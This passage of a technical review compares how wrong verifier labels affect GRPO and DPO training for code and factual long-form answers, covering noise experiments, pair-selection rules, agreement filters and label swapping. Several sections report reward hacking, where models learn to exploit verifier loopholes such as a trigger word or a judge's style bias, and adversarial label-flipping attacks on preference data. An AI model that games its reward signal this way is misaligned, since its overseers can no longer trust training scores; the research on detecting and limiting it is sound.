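Noise shared by the whole group lowered performance by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while noise that hit single programs or single results lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the figures for noise other than whole-group inversion come from only one or two runs, but both models show the same pattern. Errors in single programs or results change the order of the programs within a group, and because GRPO rescales each group's rewards, their effects don't average out as well as those of whole-group inversion.

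In a smaller experiment with one run per setting, the same team gave false passes and false failures separate rates. The best score was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the errors removed many more groups from training than they reversed. One random draw decided whether false failures applied to a group, and another decided whether false passes did. If only one applied, all programs in the group got the same reward and the model learned nothing from that group. With both rates at 30%, 49% of groups kept their correct order, 42% dropped out and 9% were reversed. The design also can't show which error is worse, since swapping the two rates leaves these percentages unchanged.

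Rad and colleagues flipped the verdict on each answer separately and varied the two error rates independently. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for two passes over 10,239 Python problems and measured how many of 594 other problems it solved at the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%. J is again 1 − r − f.

| False-support rate f | False-rejection rate r | J | Solved at first attempt |
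|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The last two rows match the theory that learning stops at J = 0 and reverses below it. The drop from 13.4% to 0.2% also shows how sharply results change near J = 0, since the two settings differ by only ten points of false support.

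At J = 0.3, false support did more damage than false rejection. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for the speed of late training, but that formula predicts faster learning in the setting without false rejections, which did worse. Their formula for the speed of early training fits better, because it predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with only false rejections as with only false support. At the start, about 87% of the model's answers were wrong. With f = 0 and r = 70%, only about 4% of answers earned a reward, and all of those were correct, so they stood out from the rest of their group. With f = 70% and r = 0, about 74% of answers earned a reward, and only one in six of those was correct.

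### Why the measured harm differs so much

Points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. It helps to ask what share of the gain from clean training survived the noise:

| Task and model | Noise | Share of the clean gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, PaLM 2-XS with DPO | 30% of pairs flipped | 90% |
| Python, Qwen3 8B | 30% of groups inverted | 95% |
| Python, Qwen3 8B | 10% of single test results flipped | 89% |
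| Python, Qwen2.5-3B | f = 20%, r = 10% | 73% |
| Python, Qwen2.5-3B | f = 0%, r = 70% | 40% |
| Python, Qwen2.5-3B | f = 70%, r = 0% | 23% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | rewards flipped on 40% of questions | 95% |

The last row shows an experiment by Lv and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes it. The model's score rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with flipped rewards and to 75.9% with clean ones.

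Much of the variation probably comes from how long training lasted and how often the noise was redrawn. Plesner and colleagues trained for 260 steps of 48 problems each, which took the model through the 374 problems about 33 times, with new errors drawn each time. If each visit has a 30% chance of inverting a problem's results, inverted visits outnumber correct ones less than 1% of the time over 33 visits, so repetition removes most of the noise. The model of Rad and colleagues saw each problem only twice, and its scores were still rising when training stopped, so slower learning showed up as a lower score. At J = 0.7 it kept 73% of the clean gain, whereas Qwen3 8B kept 98% with 15% of groups inverted, which gives the same J.

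Rad and colleagues predict that training reaches the same final accuracy with any verifier that has a positive J, and that noise changes only the speed. Their runs were too short to test this. They also predict an exception when training includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, in which case final accuracy depends on J.

The choice of model matters at least as much. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, while Qwen2.5-7B handled the same rate easily. El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained without clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the model. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score under noise by about six points.

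Some models also improve when the labels carry no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which purely random rewards raised the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in its original training. A model that improves with random rewards will seem to tolerate almost any noise. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the published tolerance figures may be too optimistic for other models.

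### Errors that follow a pattern

Random flips don't depend on what an answer says, so a model can't learn to cause them. A real verifier's errors often depend on wording, format or topic. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that this difference matters more than the error rate.

Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic problems using a checker that wrongly accepted answers with a certain trigger. When the trigger was the word "python" anywhere in the answer, the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, the model stalled at 64.3%. A third trigger worked only half the time, and the model never learned to use it. The damage depended on how much an answer gained from the trigger and how often the model produced the trigger before training. A loophole that is rare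 at first can therefore ruin the model even though it barely affects the verifier's measured accuracy.

A pattern in the label errors can also do harm when the model can't exploit it. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points over five benchmarks at a 10% noise rate, and by 9.8 points at 100%. A correction that assumes random flips failed on these labels even when given the true noise rate. rDPO makes the same kind of assumption, so it might not work on a factuality dataset even if the exact flip rate is known.

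Experiments with model-based judges fit this picture, though they vary several things at once. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. Elsewhere in the review, judges that were at most 81% accurate pushed a model below its starting point, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Random noise at an accuracy of 81% would have been nearly harmless in the experiments with inverted groups.

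### Flips chosen to do the most damage

Flipping labels does the most harm when an adversary chooses which ones to flip. Yang and colleagues studied this case on 160,000 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They trained a log-linear model on fixed numerical representations of the texts instead of fine-tuning a language model, so their results are only a rough guide to fine-tuning.

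Random flips weaken the training signal evenly, but an adversary can flip the pairs that affect training most. In a log-linear model, these are the pairs whose two responses differ most in their features. If these pairs would have supplied more than half of the initial update in the true direction, flipping them reverses the total update, even though 70% of the labels are still correct.

Yang and colleagues measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean labels, which is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. After an attack on the most influential pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for plain DPO. Deleting the most influential 30% of the pairs before training reduced it to 0.018. This is close to a best case for the defence, because it deletes the kind of pair that the attack targets and is given the expected number of flips. Deletion helped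 much less against flips that steered the model towards a chosen target. Adding it to a penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. With fewer flips, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

Factuality data usually has no adversary, and independent verifier errors mostly flip labels on pairs of nearly equal responses. Systematic errors, such as a perfect score for a biography that merges two people, can come closer to the worst case. Deleting influential pairs would be a poor defence because it would also delete correctly labelled pairs whose responses differ greatly, which are often the most useful.

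### What carries over to factuality pairs

Random flips should also have only a mild effect on DPO with factuality pairs, provided there are enough pairs. In the bound for rDPO, a flip rate of 30% leaves each pair with 16% as much information as a clean one. By that measure, the 60,000 pairs of plans were equivalent to 9,600 clean pairs. The 13,320 pairs of the Tian recipe would be equivalent to about 2,100, and to fewer in practice because their flips are not independent. Label flips could therefore do more harm with a small factuality dataset than the plan experiment suggests.

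Among the code experiments, those that flip single test results most closely match a fact-checker's errors. A program's score averages its test results, just as a biography's score averages its claim verdicts, so one wrong verdict moves one response relative to the others. The match is loose because averaging three tests removes far less noise than averaging twenty claims. Still, if only a claim verifier's error rate is known, the loss of 3 to 5 points at a 10% flip rate is a better guide to the risk than the near-zero loss from inverting whole groups.

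Several reasons for optimism in reinforcement learning don't apply to DPO on a fixed dataset:

- The errors are never redrawn. A flipped pair keeps its wrong label in every pass through the data, so further passes give the model more chances to memorise it.
- More training doesn't make up for noise, because random flips lower the margin at which DPO settles.
- False support need not be the more harmful error. It was in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, where most answers were wrong at the start. For biographies, where most claims are true, the earlier calculation found false rejections slightly more harmful.

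Some of the risk from verifier loopholes carries over to DPO. A model trained on a fixed set of pairs can't try new phrasings and learn which ones the verifier accepts. But if vague biographies already score too high, they will be the chosen response too often, and DPO will teach the model to be vague. If a recipe also samples new responses from the trained model and scores them, it restores the feedback loop and the risk of a collapse like the one Egashira and colleagues produced.

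A direct test would need preference pairs whose claims people had checked. Researchers could train one model with some of the labels flipped at random and another with the same number flipped where a real verifier errs, then have people check the claims each model makes.

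## Comparisons of pair selection: ties, minimum gaps and length limits

Choosing pairs carefully is the simplest remedy for wrong labels because it doesn't require estimating the flip rate or changing the loss. The factuality recipes below differ in how many pairs they take from each prompt, how large a score gap they require, and what the two responses must have in common.

| Recipe | Responses per prompt | Pairs taken | Minimum score gap | Other limit | Training pairs |
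|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian recipe, biographies | 10 | all | none, but no ties | none | up to 13,320 |
| Lin and colleagues, biography pilot | 10 | all | none, but no ties | none | up to 22,275 |
| Lin and colleagues, general recipe | 4 | best and worst | none stated | instruction-following scores within 0.5 | 3,315 |
| Lin and colleagues, variant | 4 | all | 0.2 | instruction-following scores within 0.5 | 5,126 |
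| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | 10 | widest gap | above 0.1 | lengths within 10% | about 3,700 |
| *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* | 8 | widest gap | none stated | lengths within 10% | not stated |

### All pairs, or only the best and worst

In the biography pilot, DPO on every untied pair raised the FActScore of Llama-2-7B from 37.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 41.6%. The general recipe trains the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 on many kinds of instruction, where a more factual answer can be less useful. The model therefore rates its own answers from 1 to 5 for how well they follow the instruction. Lin and colleagues drop pairs whose ratings differ by more than 0.5, because training on their factuality labels would also strongly encourage or discourage helpfulness.

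The experiment compared three ways of choosing the factuality pairs. The win rates come from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges which of two answers is better for each of 805 instructions. The opponent, a model trained only on helpfulness pairs, had a FActScore of 42.3%.

| Pairs from each prompt | Number of pairs | FActScore on biographies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst by factuality | 3,315 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
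| Every pair with a gap of at least 0.2 | 5,126 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Best and worst by a combined score | 6,340 | 45.1% | 50.1% |

The three rules perform about equally well. With 805 instructions, the sampling error of a win rate is about 1.8 points, and a difference of 0.1 points in FActScore over 183 biographies is too small to be meaningful.

This is the only test of a minimum gap in the three factuality papers, and it is weak. The second rule requires a gap of at least 0.2, but it also takes more pairs per prompt than the first. No run used a minimum of 0.1 or 0.3, so the result doesn't favour any particular value. The third rule drops the 0.5 limit but also changes the ranking, by adding the instruction-following score to five times the factuality score, so it only partly tests the limit.

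The second rule's filters were also strict. Four responses make six pairs, so the 3,315 prompts used by the first rule give at least 19,890 pairs, but only 5,126, about a quarter, passed the filters. The extra pairs reuse responses the first rule had already sampled, which may be why they added so little.

### Two conditions on the widest gap

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before it answers. For each of about 4,000 prompts, the team sampled ten responses and scored them with VeriScore, the claim-checking method of Song and colleagues. The paper then takes the pair with the widest gap in factual precision among those that meet two conditions:

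- score of chosen − score of rejected > 0.1
- |1 − (length of chosen / length of rejected)| ≤ 0.1

The first condition is meant to give DPO a real difference to learn from. The second requires the chosen response to be 90% to 110% as long as the rejected one. Prompts with no pair that meets both conditions are dropped. About 3,700 prompts remained, a loss of less than 10%.

A minimum gap of 0.1 excludes far fewer pairs here than in a recipe that takes all pairs. With the illustrative error rates used earlier, the widest gap among ten equally factual responses of 20 claims averages 0.23 and is below 0.1 in about 0.5% of cases. The minimum excludes pairs more often under the length condition, which leaves fewer pairs to choose from.

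*Learning to Reason for Factuality* gives results for only one minimum gap, 0.1, and one length limit, 10%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* adopts the length limit from that paper, also without trying another value, and mentions no minimum gap. Both values are therefore reasonable guesses rather than tuned settings.

### How the selected pairs did against online training

Both papers use DPO as a baseline for online reinforcement learning with GRPO. The results below from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* are averaged over six benchmarks, and the win rate is against the original model.

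| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO nearly matched the main GRPO model (last row) on precision, but its win rate was 16.6 points lower. GRPO trained on precision alone is the fairer comparison, because the DPO pairs were also ranked by precision alone, and that model's win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's. The other 10.9 points of the gap came from adding a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's.

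A DPO recipe could also consider helpfulness when it selects pairs. FLAME does this with its 0.5 limit. After DPO on its factuality pairs alone, the win rate against the model trained on helpfulness pairs rose to 40.8%, from 27.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison with the other paper is only suggestive, because the two used different models and because the answers in FLAME also grew longer, which judges tend to like.

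In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, DPO did much worse on factuality but preserved quality better. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The false-claim rate is the share of claims that the evidence does not support, averaged over biographies and a second set of long answers. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate corrected for answer length.

| Training | False-claim rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
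| Original model | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| DPO on the widest-gap pairs | 53.4% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, share of supported claims as reward | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9% |

DPO achieved 40% of the reduction that GRPO achieved with the same kind of score. In the other paper, the corresponding share of the gain after supervised fine-tuning was 86%. The lack of a minimum gap is unlikely to explain the lower share, since the widest of many gaps nearly always exceeds 0.1. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* attributes DPO's weaker result to the fixed dataset, in which even the chosen responses contain errors. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, 76.2% of the claims were false, so even the best of eight would often be mostly false. The training also differed, as one DPO run followed supervised fine-tuning and made one pass through the data, while the other started from the finished Qwen3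 model and made four.

### Length limits

A length limit helps prevent ranking by precision from teaching the model to write shorter answers. Suppose a response makes 20 claims, 14 of them true. A second response that leaves out the six false claims scores 100% and is about 30% shorter. Preferring the second response is correct, since it leaves out only false claims. But if the chosen response is shorter in most pairs, DPO can lower its loss by making all answers shorter, whether or not the missing text was false. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports that the limit helped to avoid this, though it gives no figures for a run without the limit. Its DPO model wrote more supported claims than the fine-tuned model it started from (25.7 against 17.5), so the answers didn't become empty.

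Recipes without a length limit haven't always produced shorter answers. The Tian recipe has no length limit, and its biographies gained correct claims. After DPO on Lin and colleagues' factuality pairs alone, biographies became about 5% shorter, but answers on three other test sets became 21% to 29% longer. Their limit on differences in instruction-following scores may have acted like a length limit, since such scores often favour longer answers. Whether a recipe needs an explicit length limit probably depends on how strongly precision and length are related in its samples, which a team can check before training.

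But the length limit also removes the pairs that show most clearly how to leave out doubtful claims. The all-or-nothing reward cut Qwen3-8B's biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so this large improvement came almost entirely from omission. A pair of responses with lengths within 10% of each other can show the model how to replace a false claim with a true or vaguer one, but can hardly show it how to drop half of its claims. The model may not be able to replace a false claim if it doesn't know the true facts.

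### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a binary reward, which avoids ranking responses by small differences in score. A verifier reads the whole response alongside eight retrieved passages and looks for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the verifier finds none and 0 if it finds any. Claims that the passages neither support nor contradict don't count against the response, so missing evidence distorts this reward less than it distorts a score based on supported claims.

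Under this rule, biographies with scores of 70.6% and 70.8% would normally both get 0, and training would not prefer either one. The verifier can still make mistakes, though. If it judged claims independently, a response with t true claims and k false ones would pass with probability

(1 − r)^t · f^k

Here f is the chance that the verifier misses a false claim, and r is the chance that it wrongly finds a contradiction in a true one. With f = 0.4 and r = 0.01, a response with 20 true claims passes 82% of the time. One with 19 true claims and one false one passes 33% of the time, and one with 15 true and five false passes about 1% of the time. The reward therefore separates clean responses well from those with many errors, but this depends heavily on a low r. At r = 0.05, a correct response with 20 claims would fail 64% of the time. These figures only illustrate how errors accumulate, because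 the verifier reads the whole response at once and its verdicts aren't independent.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* doesn't use the reward to make DPO pairs because, for too many prompts, every response would get the same reward. If each of eight responses has a 5% chance of passing, only 34% of prompts will have both a passing and a failing response to pair. If the chance is 1%, only 8% will. Online training has the same problem at first, but it samples new responses to the same prompts, and more of them pass as the model improves.

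The paper tested the reward only online, so its results don't show that all-or-nothing labels would make better preference pairs. The reward also differs from the usual score in several ways at once. One ablation turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5, and the trained model's general quality still suffered. In another, the same verifier rated whole responses from 0 to 10, and the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The paper concludes that the reward works because it combines a judgment of the whole response with a yes-or-no result. Strictness may also matter, since a cutoff of 0.5 gives full reward to an answer that is half false.

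The reward alone doesn't prevent short answers either. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak, the model learned to write brief, uninformative responses, which offer fewer chances to be wrong. A stronger penalty prevented this, so in this method the penalty does much of what a length limit does in DPO.

### Gap size in general preference data

Studies of general answer quality have tested gap size far more thoroughly than the factuality papers have. Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they kept seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They used DPO to train four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, for 84 runs in all, and no pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

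They repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 400 responses per prompt. In the runs below, the chosen response was always the highest-scoring one, and only the rejected response changed. The win rates are from AlpacaEval and are corrected for length.

| Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.3% |
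| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 42.3% |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |

Pairs with narrow score gaps gave by far the worst results. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, but so may the lack of a clear difference to learn, and the experiment can't separate the two. Choosing a rejected response with a score anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it made little difference. Using the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one gave results about seven points worse than the best option.

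The width of the gap can't fully explain that last drop. If the scores follow a normal curve, the highest and lowest of 400 lie about three standard deviations from the mean. Pairing the highest with a response two standard deviations below the mean gives a gap of about five standard deviations, and so does pairing the lowest with a response two standard deviations above it. The first pairing reached 49.1% and the second only 39.4%, so the problem seems to be the lowest response itself. The model would almost never write an answer as bad as the worst of several hundred, which may be why learning to avoid it does little for ordinary answers.

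Xiao and colleagues support their own explanation, overfitting, with a derivation in which the DPO loss saturates as the score gap grows and stops providing a useful signal. But the derivation includes the reward model's score gap in the loss, and the DPO loss has no such term. The argument therefore works only indirectly, if responses with very different scores are also easier for the model being trained to tell apart.

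Factuality recipes draw far fewer samples, so none of this is a reason for them to avoid the widest gap. On average, the lowest of four responses lies about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, the lowest of eight 1.4 and the lowest of ten 1.5. These are all in the range where the choice of rejected response made little difference. Wider gaps helped at such small sample sizes. Going from the best and worst of two responses to the best and worst of five raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 31.9% to 45.2%, and the other three models improved as well. The best and worst of two are a random pair put in order, so this also suggests that extreme pairs can be much better than random ones. Lin and colleagues' test did not find such an advantage over pairs with a gap of at least 0.2.

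He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR* that moderate score gaps worked best. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score responses from 0 to 9 and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on sets of 30,000 pairs. Training on pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 gave an average result over six benchmarks that was 1.29 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.42 points higher than training on pairs with a gap of 4 or more.

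The quality of the chosen response mattered more than the score gap. With the mix of gaps held the same, pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 beat pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less by 9.35 points. On a scale that ends at 9, a gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response that scores 5 or less. When comparing gaps, He and colleagues don't report holding quality constant, so some of the harm from wide gaps may come from poor responses. On a smaller set of 14,000 pairs, selecting for moderate gaps raised the average from 42.15 to 42.60, and adding the rule for high scores then raised it to 43.96.

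For factuality, the finding on quality suggests setting a minimum score for the chosen response, which none of the recipes in the first table does. A gap of 20 points can separate biographies that are 95% and 75% true, or 50% and 30% true. A minimum gap treats these pairs alike, although in the second pair DPO pushes the model towards a response that is half false. The verifier would also reverse the order of the second pair slightly more often, in about 17% of cases against 12% for the first, assuming the illustrative error rates used earlier and 20 claims per response. However, a minimum score would introduce its own bias by removing most prompts about obscure subjects, where the model makes the most errors.

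### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the minimum gap removes flipped pairs and correct ones together. One way to weigh the two is to count how many clean pairs the remaining data is worth. By the bound for rDPO, the number at a flip rate of ε is

clean-pair equivalents = pairs kept × (1 − 2ε)²

Applied to the shares of pairs kept and flipped that were calculated earlier, this gives the following values for every 100 pairs before selection:

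| Rule | True precisions 0.8 and 0.7 | True precisions 0.8 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 20 | 80 |
| Gap of at least 0.10 | 21 | 78 |
| Gap of at least 0.15 | 17 | 67 |
| Gap of at least 0.20 | 10 | 52 |

By this measure, a minimum gap of 0.10 makes almost no difference, while 0.20 halves the value of the closer pairs and removes a third of the value of the others. The measure is only a rough guide because it assumes that flips are independent and that every kept pair is equally valuable. It also treats the number of sampled responses as fixed. A team can make up for discarded pairs by sampling more, but it then has to check responses that it won't use. A higher threshold makes more sense if the model would otherwise memorise flipped labels during repeated passes.

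A minimum gap also changes which prompts remain in the training data. Responses to one prompt vary most in precision when the model gets about half of its claims right. Suppose a perfect verifier scores ten responses of 20 claims each, and each claim independently has a 50% chance of being true. At least one pair of responses will differ in precision by 0.20 or more about 98% of the time. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, this happens only about 15% of the time. A high minimum gap therefore removes many prompts that the model already answers well, along with those where it gets nearly everything wrong. The remaining prompts are mostly of medium difficulty. This may be efficient, but it leaves few examples of correcting the occasional error in a good answer.

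Pairs that pass a high threshold are also easier to tell apart, sometimes by features unrelated to truth. The clearest warning comes from Lin and colleagues, who generated the chosen responses by giving Llama-2-7B retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the rejected responses by using the same model without them. The chosen responses had a FActScore of 55.4% and the rejected ones 39.1%, an average gap of about 16 points, so most labels were probably right. DPO on these pairs nevertheless lowered the model's score to 23.5%, from 35.7% after supervised fine-tuning on the retrieval-based answers, and errors per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chosen responses containing facts the model didn't know, which taught it to make confident statements without the knowledge behind them.

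He and colleagues saw a similar collapse on general data when every chosen response came from other models and every rejected one from the model in training. The average over three benchmarks was 15.9, compared with 29.4 when the chosen and rejected responses each came from a mixture of these sources. Sampling both responses from the model in training, under the same conditions, protects against this kind of failure, but a minimum score gap does not, since pairs from a stronger and a weaker source pass it easily.

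## Comparisons of labelling: several verifiers, relabelling and sentence-level labels

Pair selection leaves the verifier's labels unchanged, but other researchers have changed the labels before training. Some required two verifiers to agree, some reversed pairs that a judge considered misordered, and one team labelled single sentences instead of whole responses.

### Two weak metrics that must agree

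Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. The model being trained wrote two summaries of each text. One was the top result of beam search, which looks for the most probable text by extending several candidates at once. The other was either the runner-up from that search or a greedy summary, made by choosing the most probable word at every step.

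Two lightweight metrics then scored both summaries against the source text. SBERTScore measures how similar the sentences are in meaning, and SummaC uses a model that predicts whether the source implies the summary. Their scales aren't comparable, so an agreement filter used only their rankings. It kept a pair if both metrics ranked the same summary higher, and DPO trained on the remaining pairs.

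The filter dropped 27% to 37% of the pairs. The table gives the trained models' results on AlignScore, a third automatic metric of factual consistency. In each comparison, both runs use labels from the first two metrics, but only the second run applies the filter.

| Texts and model | Pairs dropped | Two beam-search summaries | Beam search and greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART | 28.6% | 78.5 → 86.6 | 79.9 → 86.1 |
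| News, GPT-J | 31.8% | 71.7 → 70.9 | 70.0 → 75.8 |
| News, Llama 3.2 | 37.3% | 87.5 → 88.7 | 86.3 → 87.1 |
| News, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 34.7% | 82.8 → 83.0 | 83.1 → 83.2 |
| Reddit, BART | 29.8% | 94.7 → 94.1 | 94.4 → 94.2 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 27.3% | 95.6 → 93.7 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Reddit, Llama 3.2 | 31.4% | 91.8 → 93.5 | 91.5 → 92.9 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 28.9% | 89.2 → 90.9 | 89.3 → 89.9 |

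The filter raised the score in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in 5. The average gain was 1.5 points, but most of it came from three settings with older models on news. In the other 13, the gain averaged 0.3 points. The evidence for using two metrics is stronger, since two metrics with the filter beat the better of the two single-metric runs in 15 of 16 settings, by 2.3 points on average.

The filter itself may have little effect because of how the unfiltered run treats disputed pairs. Ye and colleagues suggest that contradictory labels reach the model in different batches, which implies that each disputed pair enters the data once in each order. The two labels then act like an arbitrary tie and pull the DPO margin towards zero, which dilutes the training signal without reversing it.

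Agreement works well against independent errors. If each of two verifiers orders a pair wrongly with probability e, and their errors are independent, the share of flipped pairs among those kept is

e² / [ (1 − e)² + e² ]

At e = 20%, the filter keeps 68% of the pairs, and 5.9% of these are flipped. Dropping the pairs on which the two verifiers disagree loses little information, because a disagreement between equally reliable verifiers gives no evidence about which response is better.

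The filter does not remove errors that both verifiers share. Two verifiers that read the same Wikipedia pages would probably both accept the biography that merges two people of the same name. Suppose 10% of pairs fool both verifiers in this way, and each verifier independently misorders 20% of the rest. The filter then lowers the flip rate from 28% to 19%, but the proportion of pairs with a shared error rises from 10% to 14%, because the filter removes only other pairs. It would drop 29% of all pairs. If all errors were independent, the same drop rate would leave a flip rate of only 4%. The number of dropped pairs is therefore a poor measure of how clean the remaining ones are.

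Ye and colleagues used two different types of metric, which should make shared errors rarer than using two models from one family. But AlignScore, like SummaC, is based on predicting whether one text implies another, so it may also give high scores to some summaries that SummaC overrates. Some of the gain may also come from including less detail. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it preferred summaries from the models without this training in seven of eight settings, often because they were more detailed.

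The same paper gives an example of bad labels from an earlier method, which always labels the beam-search summary as the better one because beam search is more factual on average. For BART on news, training with this rule on the two beam-search summaries gave an AlignScore of 62.0, against 61.9 before training. The two kinds of summary differ by only 0.4 points on average, so the labels were close to random and the model barely changed. With greedy summaries as the alternative, the score fell to 36.3, even though the beam-search summaries were 3 points better on average. Randomly flipped labels would not cause this drop. It probably happened because the label always matched the decoding method, so the model could learn whatever else distinguishes the two kinds of text.

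### A consistent bias and a noisier judgement

Tian and colleagues found that a cruder label can train a better model. Their scoring method without evidence relies on how far a model's sampled answers agree. In an ablation of this method with 12 answers per question, they compared two ways of grouping answers with the same meaning. One was a string match, which grouped two answers only if they contained the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The other was to ask GPT-3.5 whether the answers were equivalent.

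| Score of a claim | Answers grouped by | Correct claims, biographies | Correct claims, medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers in the largest group | String match | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Share of answers in the largest group | GPT-3.5 | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Spread over all groups (entropy) | String match | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Spread over all groups (entropy) | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% | 66.1% |

The string match did better than GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons. Tian and colleagues suspect that its errors always go in the same direction, while GPT-3.5 sometimes merges too many answers and sometimes too few. GPT-3.5's scores could then be closer to the truth on average and still rank pairs less reliably. Tian and colleagues write that the string match underestimates the spread. One would expect it to overestimate the spread, since it puts "Paris" and "the French capital" in separate groups, but the argument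 only requires the bias to be consistent.

As in the earlier calculation, an error that is the same for both scores doesn't change their order. But a method that is right on average and adds an independent error with a standard deviation of ten points to each score reverses 24% of the pairs whose true scores differ by ten points.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, since nobody measured how noisy GPT-3.5's grouping was and the biography results are based on only 59 people. The string match's bias probably also varies between claims. Occupations can be written in more ways than years, so a biography full of dates would score too high. The grouping method also changed how much the trained models wrote. With the largest-group score, models trained using string matching wrote 12.2 correct and 2.6 incorrect claims per biography, compared with 13.7 and 4.2 for those trained using GPT-3.5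 grouping.

Labelling by resampling only the names and other entities in a biography, instead of asking about each claim, had a larger effect. The share of correct claims was 69.3%, nearly 15 points below the best result in the table.

### Swapping pairs that a judge considers misordered

Chaduvula and colleagues apply their swap rule to general preference data. GPT-4o-mini assigns the factuality label h, which is 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated. They instruct it to count vague, incomplete or unverifiable answers as hallucinated.

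Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes. It swaps the responses if only the rejected one has h = 0, and it then sets a target margin for pairs whose labels differ:

loss = −log σ(z − βλ·Δh)

Δh is the rejected response's h minus the chosen response's h. After the swap, it is 1 if only the chosen response is factual, and 0 if both responses have the same label. The main experiments use λ = 100.

The team also created pairs by having a model insert two or three errors into correct answers. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 20,000 have one factual and one hallucinated response, 15,000 have two factual responses and 10,000 have two hallucinated ones.

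Swapping helps even with a mediocre judge. Suppose the judge passes 30% of false responses (f = 0.3) and rejects 10% of true ones (r = 0.1), and its errors are independent. It swaps a misordered pair only if it judges both responses correctly, which happens in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of cases. It reverses a correctly ordered pair only if it judges both incorrectly, which happens in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of cases. If 30% of the pairs with one true and one false response start out misordered, swapping lowers that share to 13%.

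Judge errors do more harm on pairs where the responses are equally factual. With the same error rates, the judge labels the two responses differently in 18% of pairs where both are true and 42% of pairs where both are false. F-DPO then treats these mislabelled pairs as its clearest examples.

λ determines how much harm such a mistake does. At β = 0.1, a common setting, λ = 100 gives a target margin of 10. The push on a pair then starts at 0.99995, compared with 0.5 under plain DPO, and falls to 0.5 only when z reaches 10. By then, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has changed by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. In practice, a misjudged pair pushes the model in the wrong direction at nearly full strength throughout training.

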